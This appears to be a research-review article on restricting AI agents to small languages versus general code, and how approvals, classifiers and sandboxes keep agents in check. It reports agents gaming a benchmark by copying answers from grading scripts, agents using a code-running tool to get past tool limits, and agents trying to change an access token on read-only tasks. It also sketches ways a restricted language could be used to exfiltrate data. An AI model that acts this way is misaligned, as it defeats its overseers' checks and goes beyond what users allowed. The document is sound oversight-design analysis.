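Finally, false alarms have to be very rare. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous and a checker with that error rate caught eight of them, a person would receive about 40 false alarms and eight real ones. Five out of six prompts would be safe to approve, and people would soon learn to expect that.

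## How much capability does an agent lose when its language is restricted?

An agent that has to use a restricted language can fail because the language can't express the request, or because the model writes the language badly. If the language covers a share c of requests, and the model writes a correct program for a share a of those, the agent succeeds on a share

c × a

of everything people ask for. A better model can raise a but not c. In 2023, models wrote restricted languages so much worse than Python that one research team recommended replacing them. In a later test, GPT-5 lost about one percentage point of accuracy or less when it had to keep to a small subset of Python. Weaker models still lose far more, and so do strong ones when the language is strange enough.

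### When Python beat the restricted languages

In *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 requests from the GeoQuery, SMCalFlow and Overnight datasets. After seeing ten worked examples, the model answered the same requests in each dataset's own restricted language and in Python. Some prompts also included a domain description, which lists the available operations and the types of value they accept.

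Ten examples can't show every operation in a language. GeoQuery's language has an operator called `most`, which can find the state with the most major cities. If none of the examples uses `most`, the model has to guess how it works. In Python, it can build the same query from `max` and `len`, which it has seen many times.

The table shows two of the harder tests. One requires combinations of operations that don't appear in the examples, and the other requires programs longer than those in the examples.

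| What GPT-3.5 wrote | SMCalFlow, new combinations | GeoQuery, longer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted language, examples only | 7.3% | 31.0% |
| Restricted language, with a description | 20.7% | 43.9% |
| Python, examples only | 28.0% | 57.3% |
| Python, with a description | 66.7% | 80.7% |

The headline result is the increase from the first row to the last (7.9% to 66.5% for SMCalFlow, according to the paper's abstract), which combines a change of language with a better prompt. Comparing the two rows that include a description is fairer, and the gap is still 46 points on one test and 37 on the other. Python with a description came first on all eight test sets with GPT-3.5 and on five of them with StarCoder, an open model.

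### What made Python easier

To test whether Python did better because models see a lot of it in training, Bogin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Scala and JavaScript. A language's share of public code predicted little about how well the model wrote it. Scala makes up 0.1% of a large public collection of code, Python 2.5% and JavaScript 19.6%. With descriptions, the three scored 84%, 83% and 81% on ordinary GeoQuery questions, while the original restricted language scored 62%. SQL, which is more common than Python in the same collection, scored 73%.

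A different restricted language did much better. Programs in SMCalFlow's original language average 373 characters and nest their operations about nine levels deep. A simplified version, Dataflow-Simple, has fewer operations and writes them as ordinary function calls. A request for an appointment in Central Park on Friday becomes:

```
CreateEvent(AND(at_location(Central Park), starts_at(NextDOW(FRIDAY))))
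```

On the test with new combinations, the simplified language, Dataflow-Simple, raised accuracy from 22% to 64%, close to Scala's 72%. By contrast, removing redundant keywords from Overnight's language made its programs 42% shorter but barely improved accuracy. The researchers conclude that a rare language can work nearly as well as a popular one if it resembles ordinary code and comes with a detailed description. However, Dataflow-Simple changed both the syntax and the number of operations, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

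Naming intermediate results also helped. When the example programs put everything on one line, accuracy on new combinations in SMCalFlow fell from 70% to 60%. The calendar language already names intermediate results, with labels such as `m`. A designer can therefore make a restricted language much easier for a model to write without adding any operation that has effects.

### Unfamiliar languages and newer models

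Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5. *TREAT* (2025) found that most models still scored 10 to 20 points lower in Java than in Python, but GPT-5 did not. Java is a familiar language, however, so GPT-5's result may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested the opposite extreme in *EsoLang-Bench*. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4, a set of 80 short programming problems to solve in languages invented as curiosities. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and in another, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the unfamiliar languages, no model solved more than about 11%, even with the documentation in the prompt and up to five attempts with error messages in between, and none solved any of the problems in Whitespace.

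A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave GPT-5.4 a workspace where it could save files and run programs any number of times before submitting an answer. It solved every problem in Whitespace and averaged 99.7% across four of the languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87%, GPT-5.4 mini 33% and Claude Haiku 4.5 25%. Extra test runs did little for Haiku, which stayed near the bottom in Brainfuck however many it had.

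The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it directly. In one case, Opus wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed, then wrote a Python script that generated a 24,500-byte program, which passed. When the researchers banned this method, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

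An agent could use the same method with a language meant for oversight. A checker would still work, because it examines the finished program however it was produced, but the method might well be a problem for a human reviewer, since nobody is going to read 24,500 bytes of generated code. The builder would also have to give the agent an environment for running Python, which is safe only if that environment has no access to the calendar or the mail.

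Trial runs are harder to provide when an agent's programs have real effects. A calendar program cancels meetings each time it runs, whereas a sorting program can fail a hundred times without harming anyone. The agent can practice safely only if the interpreter has a dry-run mode, so the preview it gives reviewers could also help the model write better programs.

These languages are hard by design, so the low scores are weak evidence about a language designed to be easy. TLA+, which engineers use to specify how concurrent systems should behave, is a more practical example of a rare language. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), GPT-5 wrote 26 specifications from English descriptions. All 26 were well formed, but only seven passed when a tool checked their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 24 well-formed specifications, of which three passed. The study did not compare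 these results with ordinary code, and specifying a concurrent system is difficult in any language, so some of these failures probably weren't caused by TLA+'s rarity.

### Is a page of instructions enough?

*DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* makes the optimistic case that a few examples in the prompt are enough for a model to write a small language reliably. A restricted language offers far fewer ways to write the same thing than Java does, so a handful of examples can show most of what the model needs. Such a language also usually comes with a validator. If its error messages use domain terms, such as "choose a client before an action", the agent can correct its own mistakes without human help.

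The essay argues from experience and gives no measurements. Its examples also favor its conclusion, because models' training data includes plenty of PlantUML, a notation for diagrams, and Java, in which the essay's own testing language is embedded. The essay acknowledges this and leaves open how well a smaller model would handle an entirely new language.

Microsoft's *AI Coding Agents and Domain-Specific Languages* (2025) cites research in which models given little information about a restricted language often start below 20% accuracy. With selected examples and explicit rules, accuracy rises to as much as 85%, so the paper conflicts less with the more optimistic account above than the starting figure suggests. Relevant examples made a similar difference with Gandhi and colleagues' PowerPoint language.

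Microsoft doesn't break its figures down by model or language, so it's unclear from them whether the remaining errors would persist with the best current models. In a project called DSL-Copilot, Microsoft found that models given the language's grammar got the overall structure right but still invented operations. It recommends giving the model three to five commented examples and using a compiler to check each answer and return any errors to the model.

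Returning errors to an agent can work better than extra training. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), an agent learned Cangjie, a recent programming language, by consulting the documentation and testing its code. It did better than models given extra training on Cangjie or automatically retrieved passages from the documentation.

Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, compared a brand-new restricted language directly with Python. Anka is for transforming tables of data, and each operation has exactly one form:

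```
FILTER orders WHERE amount > 1000 INTO large_orders
```

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned Anka from a guide of about 100 lines. It solved 95.8% of tasks in Anka and 91.2% in Python, and almost every Anka program was well formed. This is good evidence that even a small, older model can learn a simple new language from its prompt.

The evidence that Anka is better than Python is much weaker. The whole advantage comes from ten tasks of three to five steps each. Haiku solved all ten in Anka and six in Python. Without those tasks, the averages are 95.2% for Anka and 95.7% for Python. The overall scores also match an average over only 80 of the benchmark's 100 tasks. The 20 missing tasks are the ones Al Mazrouei designed to provoke common errors.

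In 42% of the failed Python programs, the model had reused a variable name and lost an earlier result. Anka prevents this by requiring a name for each operation's output. But Anka lacks the restrictions an oversight point needs, since it has open-ended loops and an operation for sending data over the web. Its syntax would work equally well in a language without those features.

### Quasar

Quasar avoids most of the difficulty by letting the model write Python. Mell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *QUASAR* that code written to perform actions rarely needs classes or other machinery for building large programs. They instruct the model to use only a subset of Python that includes function calls, assignments, `if` and `for`. A compiler then translates the program into Quasar's own notation of nested lists of numbers and names, which models struggled to write directly.

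Quasar separates internal code from external calls. Internal code makes comparisons, follows loops and passes values, with no effects outside the program. Anything that reads or changes the outside world is an external call, such as searching the calendar or deleting an event. The interpreter runs the internal code until it needs the result of an external call, then makes the call and puts the result into the program. With the Python script for Priya's meetings, it would first fetch the week's events. It could then unroll the loop into one copy for each event, evaluate the conditions and find that two deletions remain.

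Mell and colleagues had GPT-5 write programs for two benchmarks. GQA asks questions about everyday photographs, and the programs answer them by calling image-recognition models. AgentDojo has 93 tasks for an assistant that works with tools such as email and bank accounts.

| What GPT-5 wrote | GQA: ran without error | GQA: correct | AgentDojo: ran without error | AgentDojo: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
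| Any Python | 99.6% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 64.5% |
| The subset | 97.9% | 71.4% | 82.8% | 63.4% |
| The subset, with the compiler's errors returned | 99.5% | 72.3% | 89.2% | 67.7% |

The restriction lowers the score by 0.4 points on GQA and by 1.1 points on AgentDojo, where the difference is a single task. These figures include both kinds of loss, because a program that uses anything outside the subset fails to compile and counts as wrong. Unrestricted Python got no second try, so the last row isn't a fair comparison with it. The row does show a practical advantage of checking first, because the compiler finds a program's errors before any external call runs.

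Small models need more help to use the subset well. On a smaller set of GQA questions, GPT-4.1 nano answered 65% correctly when it had to use the subset. After training on 900 programs written by GPT-5, it answered 71% correctly, about the same as GPT-5.

This is the best evidence that restricting the language can reduce an agent's capability very little, but the restriction is mild. The model can still combine calls freely and write its own conditions, and the builder decides which external functions exist. The subset is far closer to Python than the calendar language is.

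In return for the small loss in capability, Quasar can group approvals. An ordinary interpreter stops at each external call until the user approves it. Quasar collects every call whose arguments are already known and asks the user to approve them together. This reduced interruptions by an average of 26% on both benchmarks. Only about half of the programs had calls to group, and on those the reduction was 53% for GQA and 44% for AgentDojo.

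On 80 tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires searching about 100 documents per question, the reduction was 97%. The programs for these tasks call a second model many times to read documents, and the calls can go ahead together. Few users would want to approve each of those calls, so the 97% figure probably doesn't apply to an agent that mostly changes calendars and sends mail. All of these reductions count only programs that ran successfully.

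Grouping calls reduces interruptions, but it doesn't reduce what the user has to check, because the program makes the same calls. Mell and colleagues didn't test how well users review grouped calls. If the user rejects a group, the whole program stops.

The order of effects also needs care. In the Priya script, the recipient and text of the email are known from the start. Under the rule as Mell and colleagues state it, the email would therefore go in the first group with the calendar search, and Priya would hear about the cancellations before they happened. The builder could prevent this by making the email depend on the deletions, but the user would then see three requests instead of two. In ordinary Python, the user would see four.

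Quasar also uses the dependencies between calls to run independent ones in parallel, which cut running time by 18% on GQA and 27% on AgentDojo. It can also carry uncertainty through a program. If an image model gives an uncertain answer about whether a glass contains alcohol, Quasar follows both branches of the `if` and returns every answer that remains possible. But to keep errors below about 10%, it had to leave the answer unresolved on 58% of the GQA questions and 84% of the AgentDojo tasks.

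### Programs and single tool calls

Most agents in use make one tool call at a time, so a restricted language might even increase their capability. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Wang, Chen and colleagues' code actions, CodeAct, achieved up to 20% higher success with 30% fewer turns.

Programs save tokens because most results never have to pass through the model. Suppose an agent makes n calls one at a time, each returning r tokens, and rereads the conversation at every turn. By the time it answers, it has read

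r × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens of results. Twenty results of 500 tokens each come to 105,000. A program can sort and filter the same results while it runs, and return only the 500 tokens that matter. Caching makes the rereading cheaper, but the results still take up room in the model's context.

Recent measurements mostly support the case for programs. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), programs used 84% fewer tokens than single calls with a Qwen model, 90% fewer with a Nemotron model and 70% fewer with a Gemma model. Success rose by 13 points for Qwen and 19 for Nemotron. Gemma's rise of 2.5 points could have been due to chance.

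Patel and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 requests. Eleven did at least as well with Python programs as with single calls, averaging 82% with programs and 78% with single calls. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with programs because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python couldn't read. That mistake was enough to make the average across all 14 models slightly lower with programs than with single calls. The functions only returned their own arguments, so the test measured whether models made the right calls, not whether they could use the results.

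The difference was clearer with long lists of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made up to 70 calls in one turn without leaving any out, but it began to drop calls at 72 and failed every time at 100. With a program, it handled 100 calls perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls either way.

The advantages come from loops, passing results between calls, and writing several steps at once. A restricted language can offer these without doing everything Python can. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such a language in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. Their agents write in a subset of Scala that bans features such as reflection, and each function's type records which files or services the function can reach. The compiler can then guarantee that code handling secret data cannot send it anywhere.

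On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher in this language than with ordinary tool calls. At most 8% of their programs needed a second attempt. The language is an experimental form of Scala that models can have seen very little of, so these results are encouraging for designers of new languages. But writing programs may have helped the models while the restriction held them back, and separating the two effects would require a test against unrestricted Scala. Also, none of these studies compares a language as small as the calendar one with Python on an agent's everyday tasks, using one of the best models of late 2026.

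### Fixing software

The loss is hardest to avoid when the agent's job is to write software. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) took away the usual tools of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and left them a single tool for running code. The share of tasks the agents solved changed by less than three percentage points, both on calculations and on repairs to real software. This doesn't show that the loss can be avoided, because the remaining tool ran any Python or shell command, so the agents lost some conveniences but could still do everything they could before.

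The experiment also showed that a specialized operation can be more efficient than general code. Claude normally edits a file with a dedicated command. When it had to write a Python script for every edit instead, it produced 40% more output on the software repairs. A restricted language with a good editing command could therefore save an agent work. For example, it might have just these operations:

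```
show FILE
replace TEXT with TEXT in FILE
run_tests
```

This is no safer than Python, because the agent can use `replace` to add a line to a test so that it uploads the address book, then execute the test with `run_tests`. To close this escape hatch, a checker would have to analyze the text that the agent puts into the file. That text is general code, so all the limits implied by Rice's theorem apply again. Quasar's lack of classes doesn't help either, because it restricts only the program the agent runs, not what the agent writes into files.

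Odersky and colleagues' Scala agent repaired 125 of 300 pieces of software, slightly fewer than the 130 repaired by an agent with ordinary tools. They suspect that the work relies on shell habits that are awkward to express in their language. The agent also had to start other programs to do the job, and the compiler's guarantees don't cover those programs. Protection then depends on a list of permitted commands, and the researchers recommend adding a sandbox for critical uses.

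A designer could leave out `run_tests` and let a person run the tests after reviewing the changes. The agent would then have no way around the language's restrictions, but it would be writing code without seeing it run. In the experiments with unfamiliar languages, GPT-5.4 solved almost every problem when it could test its programs freely, but at most about one in nine when it had only five attempts.

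## Why do builders return to general code, and what holds a restriction in place?

A restricted language may not stay restricted for long. Agents often finish more tasks with a shell, and programs cost less to run than long series of tool calls. Users also switch off limits that interrupt them, and every request the language can't express is a reason to add an operation. But in the most informative comparison, agents needed more operations rather than general code. A language with a few broad operations may therefore last longer than one with eighty narrow ones.

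### What agents gain from a shell

Tests on simulated office work provide strong evidence for general code. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two models 654 tasks from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with chat, shared files and project tracking. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law. The agents used single tool calls, restricted Python programs that could act only by calling the same tools, or Bash, a widely used shell.

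| Average score | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool calls | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Restricted Python | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell only | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

The shell also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than single tool calls, and adding the tools to the shell did not detectably improve results. A builder who saw these results might well remove the tools.

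The shell agents could also reach parts of the services that the tools didn't cover, and some of this access was unwanted. During development, some agents copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, and others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. Mak and colleagues blocked both shortcuts before the runs they report.

A second study separates the effect of general code from that of wider reach. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development and ERPNext for running a company. Four models succeeded on 33% to 39% of the tasks with publicly available tool catalogues, and on 73% to 79% with a terminal.

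The researchers then gave two of the models a single tool, `api_call`, which sends one request of any kind to the system. Without a shell or any way to write a program, these agents completed 73.5% and 79.2% of the tasks. With a terminal, the same models had completed 72.7% and 78.7%, at four to five times the cost. General code therefore explained almost none of the terminal's advantage, at least on tasks that mostly took a handful of requests. It would probably matter more for jobs such as updating hundreds of records.

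`api_call` has drawbacks for oversight because it can delete records as well as read them, and because the agent sends its requests one at a time, so nobody sees a complete plan. But each request is short and structured, which makes it much easier to check against a policy than a shell script.

The results also varied greatly between the three catalogues. These figures are for Claude Opus 4.6:

| System | Tools | Tasks of a kind the tools could handle | Success on those tasks with tools | Success on those tasks with a terminal |
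|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 120 of 330 (36%) | 30.0% | 80.8% |
| GitLab | 81 | 127 of 192 (66%) | 69.3% | 81.9% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 197 of 207 (95%) | 72.4% | 75.6% |

None of ServiceNow's 83 tools could order an item from the service catalogue, which 90 tasks required. Where a suitable tool existed, it often accepted only some of the fields that a task required. ERPNext's seven tools could create, read and update records of almost any type. They couldn't delete anything, but this ruled out only the ten tasks that asked for a deletion.

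This is encouraging for designers because it shows that a language can leave out a dangerous effect and still cover 95% of a set of tasks. The remaining operations can still be dangerous, since a general `update` could overwrite every price in the company's records.

Bechard and colleagues deliberately used the catalogues as they found them, so their results may reflect poor tool maintenance more than restriction itself. Agents can do well with better tools. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), agents with a large set of task-specific tools performed better and cost less than agents that used a web browser. They scored 8.4 points lower on average when they had to search for the right tools than when the researchers supplied them.

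SQL can also compete with a more general interface. Arize, a company that sells software for evaluating AI systems, compared an agent with instructions for using SQL to one that saw the database as a set of files. The two agents did about equally well on simple lookups, but the SQL agent was more accurate overall. Arize attributes this to the SQL agent's ability to save query results locally and process them with ordinary shell tools. The better design therefore used a restricted language to fetch the data and general code to process it.

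### Why tool calls became code

Between 2025 and 2026, several companies moved from single tool calls to programs that call tools, mainly to save tokens. An agent that makes single calls through the Model Context Protocol usually loads a description of every available tool before it starts, and it then has to read every result.

Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, proposed an alternative in September 2025. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai convert the tools into functions in TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript, and have the model write a program that calls them. They argue that models have been trained on code from millions of real projects but only on contrived examples of tool calls. They report that agents could handle more tools this way, but give no figures.

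Anthropic described the same approach in November 2025, with the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer record. If the model calls tools one at a time, the transcript passes through it twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program can copy the transcript without the model reading it. Anthropic says that loading only the necessary tool descriptions cuts the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, a 98.7% reduction, though this figure comes from a worked example and is not an average over real tasks.

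Upkeep was another reason for Cloudflare. Its services have over 2,500 endpoints, the addresses to which software can send requests, and the company had been writing tools for one product at a time. Carey says in *Code Mode*, a later post with the same main title, that hand-maintained tool servers could not keep up. Cloudflare replaced them with two tools that run JavaScript, one to search the endpoints' documentation and one to call the endpoints, so new products need no new tools. The descriptions of the two tools take up about 1,000 tokens, whereas describing every endpoint as a tool would take 1.17 million.

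Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) reports that by March 2026 code mode was the default on all of the company's portals, which combine several tool servers behind one address.

The largest savings are measured against an agent that loads everything in advance, which few builders would do with 2,500 endpoints. When Red Hat replaced individual tools with a single one that runs Python, token overhead fell by 53% on identical tasks, which is probably closer to what an ordinary agent would save. Long lists of tools seem to increase token use more than they reduce accuracy. When Patel and colleagues put 128 function descriptions in the prompt, most of them irrelevant, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on average with single calls and did not fall with programs.

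Switching from separate tools to code mode removes information that an approval system can use. When an agent calls separate tools such as `list_events` and `delete_event`, a rule can allow the first and require approval for the second. In code mode, the agent calls the same tool every time and passes it a block of JavaScript.

Varda and Pai's design still allows checks. The generated code can't reach the internet, and each call it makes goes to a supervising program that holds the passwords and access keys. The supervisor could block a deletion while the code is running, but, as with any sandbox, earlier calls would already have taken effect.

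### Rules that users write for themselves

Users can also undo a restriction. Claude Code lets them write rules that allow certain shell commands to run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. Anthropic also says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole interpreter, such as Python, but not which group these percentages describe. If they describe all active command-line users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed arbitrary code. If they describe only the people who wrote rules, about 24% of active users allowed it.

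The rule `Bash(python:*)` permits any command that starts with `python`. A developer might add it after approving the same test script for the tenth time. A rule for that one script would be safer, but the approval prompts would return with the next script. The broad rule stops the prompts for every Python script, but it also lets the agent run one that deletes the developer's files.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

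A rule that allows every shell command can be reasonable inside a sandbox. The published settings for *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) include such a rule, turn on Claude Code's sandbox and forbid web access. They block `curl` and `wget`, two commands that download from the web, but a Python script can open a connection without either, so only the sandbox can reliably keep the agent offline.

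Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so its classifier still judges those commands. The rule stays in the user's settings and applies again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic says that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to skip the checks entirely. The classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, though this figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were right. People have less reason to remove a restriction that rarely interrupts them, so reducing interruptions may do more to preserve it than making it harder to switch off.

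### How a small language grows

*LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World*, an essay by a developer who built an AI controller for a telescope, describes a plan for a language that could only take photographs, focus and point at objects in the sky. The developer dropped the plan after concluding that the language would also need an interpreter, then loops, then branches, and would end up reinventing a general-purpose language. The project used restricted Python instead.

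The calendar language could grow in the same way, one sensible request at a time:

| Request that the language can't express | What the designer adds | What a checker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Move Tuesday's meeting to Thursday | `move` | Nothing, but it has one more effect to consider |
| Cancel the project review and email everyone invited | `for each` | It can't name the recipients until the program has read the calendar |
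| If Priya hasn't sent the budget by noon on Friday, cancel our meetings | `if`, `wait until` and a mailbox search | It can't tell in advance whether the program will cancel anything |
| Keep proposing times until Priya accepts one | `repeat until` | It can't guarantee that the program will finish |
| Check the train times before choosing a slot | `fetch`, for any web address | It can't list the places where data might go |

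`fetch` is an escape hatch. The easiest operation to add is often the one that weakens the restriction most. A narrower operation, such as one that looks up trains on a single approved website, would also have met the request, and `repeat until` could have a limit of five attempts. But the designer would have to build more narrow operations for flights and hotels, while `fetch` covers them all.

Workflow files on GitHub, the code-hosting service, are easy to check except where an escape hatch allows general code. A file lists the events that start the workflow, the jobs and the order of the steps, and software can read all of this before anything runs. But a `run` step can contain any shell command, so the software can identify where the step comes in the workflow but can't, in general, determine what it will do.

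Designers can also leave a way to run general code in a restricted language without noticing. Bechard and colleagues limited agents to 83 tools, and on 12 ServiceNow tasks the agents needed data that no tool could return. One of the tools could create a "script include", code that runs on ServiceNow's server. The agents got around the limits of the other tools by using this one to write and run programs that fetched the data. Bechard and colleagues observe that this was harder to audit than an ordinary request for the same data.

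### Subsets of a familiar language

A subset of Python or Scala avoids part of this growth, since it can include conditions and loops over finite lists from the start. The telescope developer allowed only certain libraries, had software inspect the structure of each program before it ran, and used a sandbox. In the tests of Quasar, a restriction of this kind lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about a point or less.

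Anthropic and OpenAI both offer developers a related arrangement, in which the model writes programs that call tools from a fixed catalogue. Mak and colleagues' restricted Python works this way. It scored 3.5 points higher than single tool calls on TheAgentCompany and 1.5 points lower on APEX-Agents, though the second difference could be due to chance. So a builder who already has a catalogue can switch from single calls to restricted programs with little or no loss in performance, and a checker can then read each program before it runs.

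The programs still scored 7 to 22 points below the shell, so a builder who is free to use a shell will want to. On TheAgentCompany, only 65% of the programs ran successfully, compared with 93% of single calls, and a program that crashes partway can leave the job half done.

A one-line change can also remove a subset's protection, because a library added to the approved list may be able to open files or contact servers. The person who maintains that list has as much influence over what the agent can do as the person who designed the language.

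### Languages that models help to build

Small languages used to take a lot of work to build, so general code was the natural choice for all but the largest projects. Models can now write much of the necessary software. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* describes how a model helped its author design a short text format for presentations that reveal a diagram one step at a time, and build a tool that turns the format into slides. The model could then write presentations in that format.

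The essay still warns that designing and maintaining a language takes real upfront work. *LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World* is more optimistic and suggests building a language for a few similar tasks, then deciding from experience whether to keep it. Neither essay measures the work involved or tests whether such languages stay small.

Making restricted languages easier to build also makes it easier to add operations to them. If an agent can propose an operation such as `fetch`, write the code for it and update the checker to accept it, the language restricts very little. A person should therefore approve each new operation. This seems much more practical than approving each program, because new operations should be rare and the reviewer can take time over them.

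The tools agents write for themselves could help a designer decide what to include. In another part of their experiment, Mak and colleagues encouraged agents with a shell to save useful scripts for later tasks. Ten of the 15 scripts the agents used most on TheAgentCompany did the same sort of work as tools in the fixed catalogue, such as reading chat messages. Three of the other five handled PDF files, including one that read text from scanned pages. A designer could then add an operation for reading scanned PDFs without giving every agent a shell.

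### General code for reading, a small language for effects

Builders don't have to choose one language for everything. An agent could use sandboxed Python to read and calculate, then switch to a small language for anything that has serious effects. For the Priya request, a Python program with read-only access could find the one-to-one meetings and produce this:

```
cancel_event "One-to-one, Tue 8 Dec 10:00" notify_none
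cancel_event "One-to-one, Fri 11 Dec 11:00" notify_none
email Priya "I am travelling next week, so I have cancelled our meetings."
```

Only this short program can change the calendar or send mail, so only it needs approval. It lists the exact meetings, which a reviewer can compare with the calendar. The language can stay small because the Python handles conditions, loops and arithmetic.

The program doesn't show how the Python code chose the two meetings, and a checker that is given only the three lines can't determine whether the email contains something the code read in the calendar. The safest assumption is that anything the code produces may contain private data, but then a person has to read every email before it goes to someone outside the company.

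Cloudflare's code mode is the nearest deployed example. It separates general code from the functions that have effects, but it doesn't separate those functions by how much harm they could do. The JavaScript can call functions that look up a setting and functions that delete a website's records. Users can choose which permissions to grant when they connect an agent. They could withhold permission to delete, but then the agent couldn't delete anything even with their approval.

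*LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World* suggests dividing the work according to how much it depends on feedback. An agent that fixes code and reruns the tests needs each result before it can choose the next step, so direct calls suit it. For a change to people's access permissions, a team would rather see the whole plan before the change is made. The proposal is sensible, but the essay reports no trial of it.

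### Escape hatches with their own approval

Some requests will always fall outside the language, and if these are simply refused, users may abandon the restriction. A designer can instead provide an escape hatch that is slower and more visible than the normal route. Any program that used the escape hatch would have to include a word such as `run_code`, so that a checker could always detect its use. The program would also need separate approval, and the log would record the code and who approved it.

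Claude Code's auto mode uses something similar. Its classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending an organization's code or passwords to an outside address, and organizations can add others. To carry out such an action, users have to run the command themselves or leave auto mode.

Running the single command is a good escape hatch because it applies to one action and requires a deliberate step from the user. Leaving auto mode is a worse one because a user who leaves it to send one file may forget to switch back. If they choose the mode that skips permission checks, they also lose protection against unrelated mistakes. Anthropic gives no figures on how often users do either.

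### Limits that the builder can't easily remove

A restriction may last longer if someone outside the project requires it. A bank's compliance department, for instance, might insist that agents use only approved operations. Mak and colleagues recommend restricted programs for organizations whose security or compliance policies require a fixed catalogue, but they don't name such an organization or test whether its policy lasted.

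A duty to keep records would probably be weaker support for a restricted language, because a company could meet it without one by logging every call that a Python program makes. Only a duty to review a plan before it runs would favor programs that a person or a checker can understand in advance.

The agent's account can also limit what the agent does. Bechard and colleagues argue that a list of permitted shell commands offers little protection, because one permitted `curl` command can reach everything the account can reach. They recommend accounts with narrow permissions, and read-only accounts for agents that only look things up.

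Test results suggest that giving agents read-only accounts would help. On 465 tasks that asked only for information, terminal agents tried to change something nine times. In one of these tasks, the user wanted to see the access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one. A read-only account would have blocked such attempts whatever code the agent wrote, in any language.

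The researchers also recommend keeping the password in a separate program that adds it to each request, so the agent never sees it. Their test system, however, stored the login details where the agent could read them.
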